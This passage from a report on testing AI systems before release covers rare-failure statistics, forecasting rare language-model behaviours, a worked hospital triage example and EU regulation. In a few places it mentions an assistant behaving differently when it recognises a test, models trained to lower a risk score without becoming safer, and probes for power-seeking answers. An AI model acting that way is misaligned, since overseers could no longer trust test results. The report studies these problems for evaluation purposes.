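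*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects with data from real inspections. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Some versions allow for some defects being easier to find than others, as *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* explains, but only two lists of defects provide little information for estimating those differences.

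Teams that look for different things cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If a team of three nurses and a team of three engineers each find 12 failures, and only four are found by both, the formula gives a total of 36. But the overlap may be small because the nurses were testing for medical faults and the engineers for software faults. Several teams with the same brief and varied backgrounds would give a better estimate. Even then, the estimate doesn't include failures that none of the teams could have found, and it doesn't show how often the undiscovered failures will occur.

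### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft software faced the problem of rare failures long before chat models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would typically take over a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take about 114 years.

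Butler and Finelli used data from a real program to examine whether developers could shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. The trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester has no other grounds for confidence, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

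Developers may have other grounds for confidence, such as a good record with similar products, but these are also limited. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, the chance that the next succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. Ten successes out of ten leave a one in 12 chance of failure. Another suggestion was to have separate teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. In experiments this helped less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one team is usually hard for the others. Separate teams of testers also usually find the same inputs hard.

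Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products, such as telephone switches, have been extremely reliable. But their makers had the statistics to prove it only after many copies had been in use.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula as the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. But fatal crashes will happen, and measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

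Fleets have grown since then. At the same speed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a company with that many cars on the road has usually released them already, and the miles driven before a software update may not count as evidence about the updated version.

Most AI systems don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and a hospital can learn more from fewer cases by testing dangerous conditions separately. Of its 60,000 patients a year, perhaps 60 are bleeding internally while taking a beta blocker. If the assistant passes 300 independent cases of this kind, the upper limit on its failure rate for these patients is 1%, or 0.6 missed patients a year. To establish the same limit with randomly chosen patients, the hospital would need 300,000 clean cases, or five years of patients. Testing separately works here because the nurses already know which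 condition is dangerous and roughly how common it is.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. Because a chat model's answers vary, each query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the answer the tester saw was fine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability, and they use near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

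The method estimates this probability, p, for every test query and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). It then plots the scores of the ten riskiest queries, each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the riskiest query's score in a much larger set.

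Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Most of the experiments concerned misuse. A model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances, and Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off.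 About a third of the forecasts were too low, which would make a model look safer than it is.

They also tested for behaviour nobody had asked for. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as instructions to assist with sales or medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for a simpler method. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

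Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and their forecasts cover at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. OpenAI's replay of real conversations could supply suitable queries, though it can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A service with a billion messages a day would still need to extrapolate further than anyone has checked.

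The probability of one particular sentence is easy to calculate, but a model can do the same harm in many other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) improve this part of the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each of its answers by how likely the original model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but the tester must have access to the model's internal workings.

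They also used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This is an easy test, partly because the larger part is only 2.3 times the size of the smaller. It is also easy because the set contains 25 rewordings of each of 309 original queries, and a random split puts rewordings of the same original in both parts. However, rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

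Forecasts were less accurate in a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low, although the full set of prompts was only about nine times as large as the test set.

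They give two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The points may curve upwards beyond the range of the test, or the real queries may include a rare and risky kind that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were of this kind. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the common queries carry no information about the rare ones, no way of fitting the line can correct for their absence.

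Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

### When test conditions differ from use

Every figure so far is valid only if conditions occur in the same proportions in the test as in real use. The same is true of the two-team estimate if it is meant to count the failures that users will meet. Without some link between test and use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures may all lie in conditions that the test almost never includes. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chat models and found that the test prompts were more than three times as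 similar to one another as to the real queries. This mismatch matters less for tests of misuse, because those sets are meant to imitate attackers.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* how much the choice of prompts matters. They estimate the probability of rare behaviours, such as extremely long answers, with as few as 200 queries. Their method keeps the prompts that come closest to the behaviour, searches for similar ones that come closer still, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For example, if one prompt in ten passes at each of four steps, the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000. But a program assembles the prompts from fragments of words, and changing its settings changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the estimates as a way to compare models, not to forecast what users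 will see.

A developer who knows roughly how the test differs from use can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a relative types the complaint in 2% of real cases, and the 3,000 clean test cases included none of these. The assistant might fail on all of them, so the limit is 2% plus about 0.1% (3/n) for everyone else, or 1 in 48. If the test included every kind of case, but some are up to five times as common in use as in the test, the limit is five times 3/n, or 1 in 200. The hospital can estimate how common relatives are by counting them in its waiting room for a week, but it can't do this for a kind of case that it hasn't recognised.

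Difficult cases chosen by experts don't match real use. If the assistant fails at least as often on them as on ordinary patients, a clean result gives a cautious upper limit on its failure rate in real use. But nurses choose cases that nurses find difficult, and a model that relies on a scanner mark or an odd turn of phrase may pass those and fail on one that nurses find easy.

An assistant that recognises a test may behave differently in use, even when the test inputs perfectly match those it will receive there. All 3,000 cases may then show only how the assistant behaves in tests, and running 30,000 more would not help. However, a failure that the developer can reproduce shows that the system is capable of it, whatever the test conditions were, though not how often it will happen in use.

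## Judging the evidence before release

The hospital now has nurses' notes, silent trial results and upper limits on several failure rates, and someone has to decide whether patients should use the triage assistant. A written file can bring this evidence together. The reviewer should come from outside the team that built the assistant, because people who have worked on a product for two years find it hard to reject.

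### What the file should contain

| Part of the file | What the reviewer should find | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The patients, languages, equipment and staffing the assistant is meant for | "For use in hospitals" |
| Experts | Their jobs, their ties to the maker, the version and tools they had, and the hours they spent | "Reviewed by clinicians" |
| Conditions tested | The number of cases and failures for each | Only a total |
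| Conditions left out | Each one, with the reason | No such list |
| Worst group | Its failure rate and margin of error | Groups chosen after the test |
| Expert concerns | Who raised each one and what anyone did about it | "Noted" |
| Decision rule | Thresholds, with a date and a signature | A date later than the results |

The reviewer can use the details about the experts to judge how much weight to give a session that found nothing. Finding no problems in a month with the finished product is far more reassuring than finding none in an afternoon with an early version. The reviewer should also ask a few of the experts whether the file describes their findings correctly, especially if a confidentiality agreement stops them from objecting in public.

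Makers have little reason to list every condition they didn't test. The reviewer can reconstruct most of that list by looking for a test of each operating condition. If the operating conditions include complaints in Spanish and the test had none, the maker should either run that test or withdraw the claim.

### A file that should fail

Suppose that on 1 March the hospital sets three conditions for release. A miss means proposing level 3, 4 or 5 for a patient who needs level 1 or 2. The assistant may miss at most 3% of urgent patients overall and at most 5% in any group named in the plan, and no nurse's concern about a possible death may still be open. Testing starts a week later:

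| Who typed the complaint | Urgent cases | Missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, in English | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Patient, in Spanish | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Patient, in a mixture of both | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Relative | 60 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |

The file should fail because the assistant missed nine of the 60 patients whose relatives did the typing. Its average miss rate is well within the limit, and compares well with that of nurses working alone if they miss 10%, but the result for this group is unlikely to be bad luck. If the true miss rate were 5%, nine or more misses would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

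One of the nurses had already reported that when a patient's daughter wrote "I", the assistant seemed to assume the patient was young. An engineer had replied that relatives rarely type. He was right, but that only explains why the average looks good. If relatives type for 2% of urgent patients, missing 15% of those patients adds just 0.3 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

A rule written after the test could easily have allowed the assistant's release. For example, the developer could have grouped relatives with patients who type in English. The combined group has 17 misses in 860 cases, or 2.0%.

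The rule also has to cover groups with too few cases. One miss in 40 is below the 5% limit, but the true rate for patients who mix languages could be as high as 11%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the hospital would need 59 cases without a miss, or 93 with one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That danger is misuse, but a hospital could also add safeguards instead of treating an inconclusive result as a pass.

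Concerns that aren't backed by numbers also need a rule, or decision-makers will favour the measured results, as OpenAI did when it overruled its testers' unease about GPT-4o. If any tester raises a concern about serious harm, the hospital could delay the release until someone has designed and run a test for it.

The project can continue after a failed file. The hospital could narrow the operating conditions to patients who type for themselves, if a nurse can check at any hour who is typing. Or the developer could fix the problem and test the assistant on new cases from relatives.

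### Advice on experts and conditions of use

Most official guidance on these points is voluntary. The best-known US example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, whose Measure function covers testing. Under it, organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation with a high tolerance for risk could consult hardly anyone. The framework is firmer about test conditions, calling for performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".

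In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. One is to use expertise from several disciplines throughout the product's life. Another is to test the device under "clinically relevant conditions", which includes looking at important subgroups and at how clinicians and the device work together. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell most such devices, but the principles are not legal requirements.

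The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but signing it is one way for companies to show that they meet binding duties. Under the code, companies are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators for the most capable models, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for evaluators and found none. The code addresses large-scale dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system, so it would not cover a wrong triage level.

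### Binding duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and the triage of emergency patients is one of them. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The main provisions on testing leave a good deal to the maker:

| Article | Wording | What the maker decides |
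|---|---|---|
| 9 | Testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Which metrics and thresholds |
| 10 | Data suited to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use | How closely the data must match |
| 15 | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Which level is appropriate |

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* comes closest to the hospital's decision rule. Makers must test a system before release against thresholds they set beforehand, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. But Article 9 doesn't require a separate threshold for each group, so a maker might set only one for the average across groups. It also doesn't require domain experts to take part in testing.

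The European Commission's *Article 10* is more specific about the environment. It requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people the maker intends the system to be used on, and it requires the maker to identify gaps in the data. A company that sells the triage assistant in Seville would have trouble defending a test that used only complaints from Dublin. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* also requires accuracy and robustness to stay consistent throughout the system's life.

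None of these three articles applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the standards meant to spell out the requirements were late, as were the national authorities. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

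Systems released before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported criticism of this exemption while the amendments were still being negotiated. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it a loophole that encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early. Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system released before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely. A company whose testing finds a serious fault in an exempt system may also hesitate to redesign it, because doing so could bring the whole system under the Act.

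According to the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the EU AI Act generally doesn't cover testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets makers run these tests under a written plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments extended this permission from the uses in Annex III to many products in Annex I, including medical devices. Article 60 is not in the chapter that the EU postponed, so its limits on real-world tests have presumably applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, more than a year before the duty to test takes effect.

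People must give informed consent before they take part in a live test, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. If this applies to patients in a silent trial, a trial in an emergency department might leave out many of the sickest patients, because those who arrive unconscious can't consent. The file should state how many patients the trial excluded for this reason and how ill they were.

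### What makers have published about their tests

AI medical devices that analyse images of the eye illustrate how much public evidence a reviewer can find. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device for ophthalmic image analysis* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 such devices approved in Europe, Australia or the United States, most of them for detecting diabetic eye disease. Seven (19%) had no peer-reviewed evidence, another eight had a single validation study, and the most studied device had 22.

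The researchers found 131 studies in total. They give these figures:

| Feature | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the manufacturer | 50 | 38% |
| Stated which version of the model they tested | 35 | 27% |
| Calculated beforehand how many cases they needed | 29 | 22% |
| Compared two or more devices directly | 10 | 8% |
| Let the device affect patients' care | 11 | 8% |

Patients' ages were missing about half the time and their ethnicity in 79% of cases, so it would often be impossible to work out how accurate a device was for the group it served worst. The best-studied devices had been externally validated in several countries, while others had no external validation. Of the 29 studies that calculated a sample size, five didn't reach it.

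Regulators may have seen more evidence than the review covered. Only the FDA had published summaries of the trials behind its approvals, and 35 of the 36 devices had European approval. So the review doesn't show that makers left seven devices untested, but a hospital that wanted to buy one of them would have had no published study to check.

The lack of independence is also not entirely clear-cut. Most of the other 81 studies counted as dependent because at least one researcher had ties to the manufacturer. Such researchers may know best how to operate the device, but they also have an interest in the result. A hospital can ask for the manufacturer's data and have its own staff recount the failures, which costs much less than a new study.

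### Outside testing of frontier models

Outsiders who want to test the most capable general models usually depend on the developer for early access and often for permission to publish, as under OpenAI's terms for its assessors. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. A company can change a voluntary framework as a deadline approaches, so the reviewer should check which version was in force when testing began.

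For these models, the file should also record how long outside testers had with the model, which safeguards were switched on, and whether testers could see the model's written reasoning. Testers need time to follow up what they find. An expert who receives the model a few days before launch can report a strange answer but has little time to find out how often it occurs.

Cost restricts outside testing even after release, when anyone can pay to use a model. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a Stanford project that compared 30 language models in 42 scenarios. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open ones needed about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. Few universities in poor countries could afford this.

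### Places and languages that tests leave out

Dias describes a wider gap between rich and developing countries. Testers work mostly in English, which fewer than 20% of the world's people speak, and their methods reflect the concerns of the countries where they were developed. A widely used test of bias in language models covers nine characteristics, including race, religion and disability. It omits caste, although caste discrimination is widespread in India. A model with a perfect score could therefore still produce output that insults millions of Indian users.

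Translation alone doesn't solve this. To adapt the test for India, local researchers first reviewed its questions by hand, removing some and writing others. Annotators checked that the questions made sense in an Indian context. The team then machine-translated them into seven languages, had people correct the translations, and developed new measures before it could test any models. This takes months, and Dias's interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America suggest that the necessary money, computing power and training are often lacking.

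The brief shows where tests are missing but doesn't measure how many failures result. Even so, a reviewer in Chennai has good reason to reject a file that splits results by US census racial categories and has none for Tamil. The company could run the missing tests with local experts, or remove India from the operating conditions until it has run them.

### Testing the model and testing the product

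A hospital usually buys or rents its chat model, then adds instructions, the queue software and the tablets. The model's developer may have tested it thoroughly without knowing about any of these. Suppose the model proposes a safe level for 98% of complete complaints, but the tablets cut off 5% of complaints and the model gets all of those wrong. The product then proposes a safe level for only about 93% of complaints (0.98 × 0.95), but the developer's tests would still show 98%.

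Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* argues for testing both models and complete systems, and for using the results of each to inform the other. The hospital can use the system test to judge whether the product is safe enough, and the model test to help explain a failure. If the model handles a complaint correctly in a plain text box but not on the tablet, the fault is probably in what the hospital added.

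The builder of the product also needs to know what the model's developer has already found. The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and provide technical access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text shows. A developer can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and a hospital that sees such a sentence should look for another model.

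An update raises all these questions again. Only 27% of the eye studies stated which version they had tested, so buyers usually can't tell whether the evidence applies to the current product. For the triage assistant, the file should name the exact version of the model, the instructions, the queue software and the tablets. After a change to any of them, the hospital reruns its saved tests and checks each group against the original limits. It need not repeat the whole silent trial after correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions, but it should after the supplier changes the model, because a new model is practically a new product. The hospital's contract should therefore forbid the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

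### Strict gates and staged release

One argument for requiring companies to produce strong evidence before anyone uses their systems is that patients shouldn't be the ones who discover a fault. Companies also have a commercial reason to launch early, and withdrawing a product that thousands of people rely on is harder than delaying it. The arguments against are that testing takes time and money that small companies may not have, that patients who could benefit have to wait, and that testing can't find every failure.

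In December 2024, Microsoft brought together specialists from eight other fields to see how those fields handle this. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and medical devices have strict tests before release, which give strong assurance of safety but are expensive and slow to adapt. These tests often came about after well-documented disasters. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, the thing under test and its surroundings keep changing, so testers mainly try to learn about risks, and a bad result doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The specialists also warned that early regulatory choices are hard to undo.

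Microsoft sells AI systems and has an interest in flexible rules, but the specialists came from outside the company, and their examples don't all favour one side. The experience with medicines, for instance, suggests that heavy emphasis on testing before release can come at the expense of monitoring afterwards. Rules that are strict in law may also be less strict in practice. Microsoft lists medical devices among its strict examples, yet some of the eye devices reached the market without a published study. The studies of FDA recalls offer some support for more clinical testing, but not enough to show how strict the requirements for release should be.

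AI resembles both groups. A chat model may change several times a year, as software does, and its users keep finding new things to ask. But a triage assistant that overlooks a bleeding patient does the same kind of harm as a bad drug. It therefore makes sense to base the amount of testing on the use, as Microsoft reports for genome editing and nanotechnology, where risks are hard to judge until someone has a particular application in mind. The same chat model might need little testing to suggest recipes but a great deal to sort emergency patients.

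Staged release is a compromise in which a few people use the system first. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, and a hospital needs a week to notice and switch it off. At one hospital with 200 patients a day, the assistant would make about 1.4 such mistakes in that week. If 50 such hospitals had started on the same day, it would make about 70.

This works only if somebody is watching, and often nobody is. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe most existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose to treat it as a statistical test. The maker decides beforehand how large a fall in performance would matter, called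 τ, and then tests whether

performance at release − performance now > τ

Someone has to find out the right answer for each patient, which can be slow and expensive. This is even harder for small groups of patients. Suppose the assistant misses 2% of urgent patients at release. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 4%, the hospital needs the outcomes of about 390 urgent patients. At 20 a day, that takes less than three weeks. But if relatives type for only 2% of urgent patients, collecting 390 of those cases would take more than two and a half years.

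Monitoring therefore can't replace the earlier test for the relatives, whom the hospital can study in advance by having nurses write cases. It works better for failures that are common enough to show up quickly and that staff can correct before they do harm. The hospital could reasonably require the triage assistant to meet a strict standard for urgent patients, including the worst group, and then begin with a limited release in which an experienced nurse checks every decision.

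The limited release needs its own signed and dated decision rule. For example, the hospital could pause the release if the assistant misses three or more of the first 100 urgent patients, a result the hospital would have within about a week. This rule has an 88% chance of triggering a pause if the true miss rate is 5%, and an 8% chance of triggering an unnecessary one if the rate is 1%. Because a pause may be unnecessary, the hospital should agree with the maker in advance on what happens during one and who can end it.
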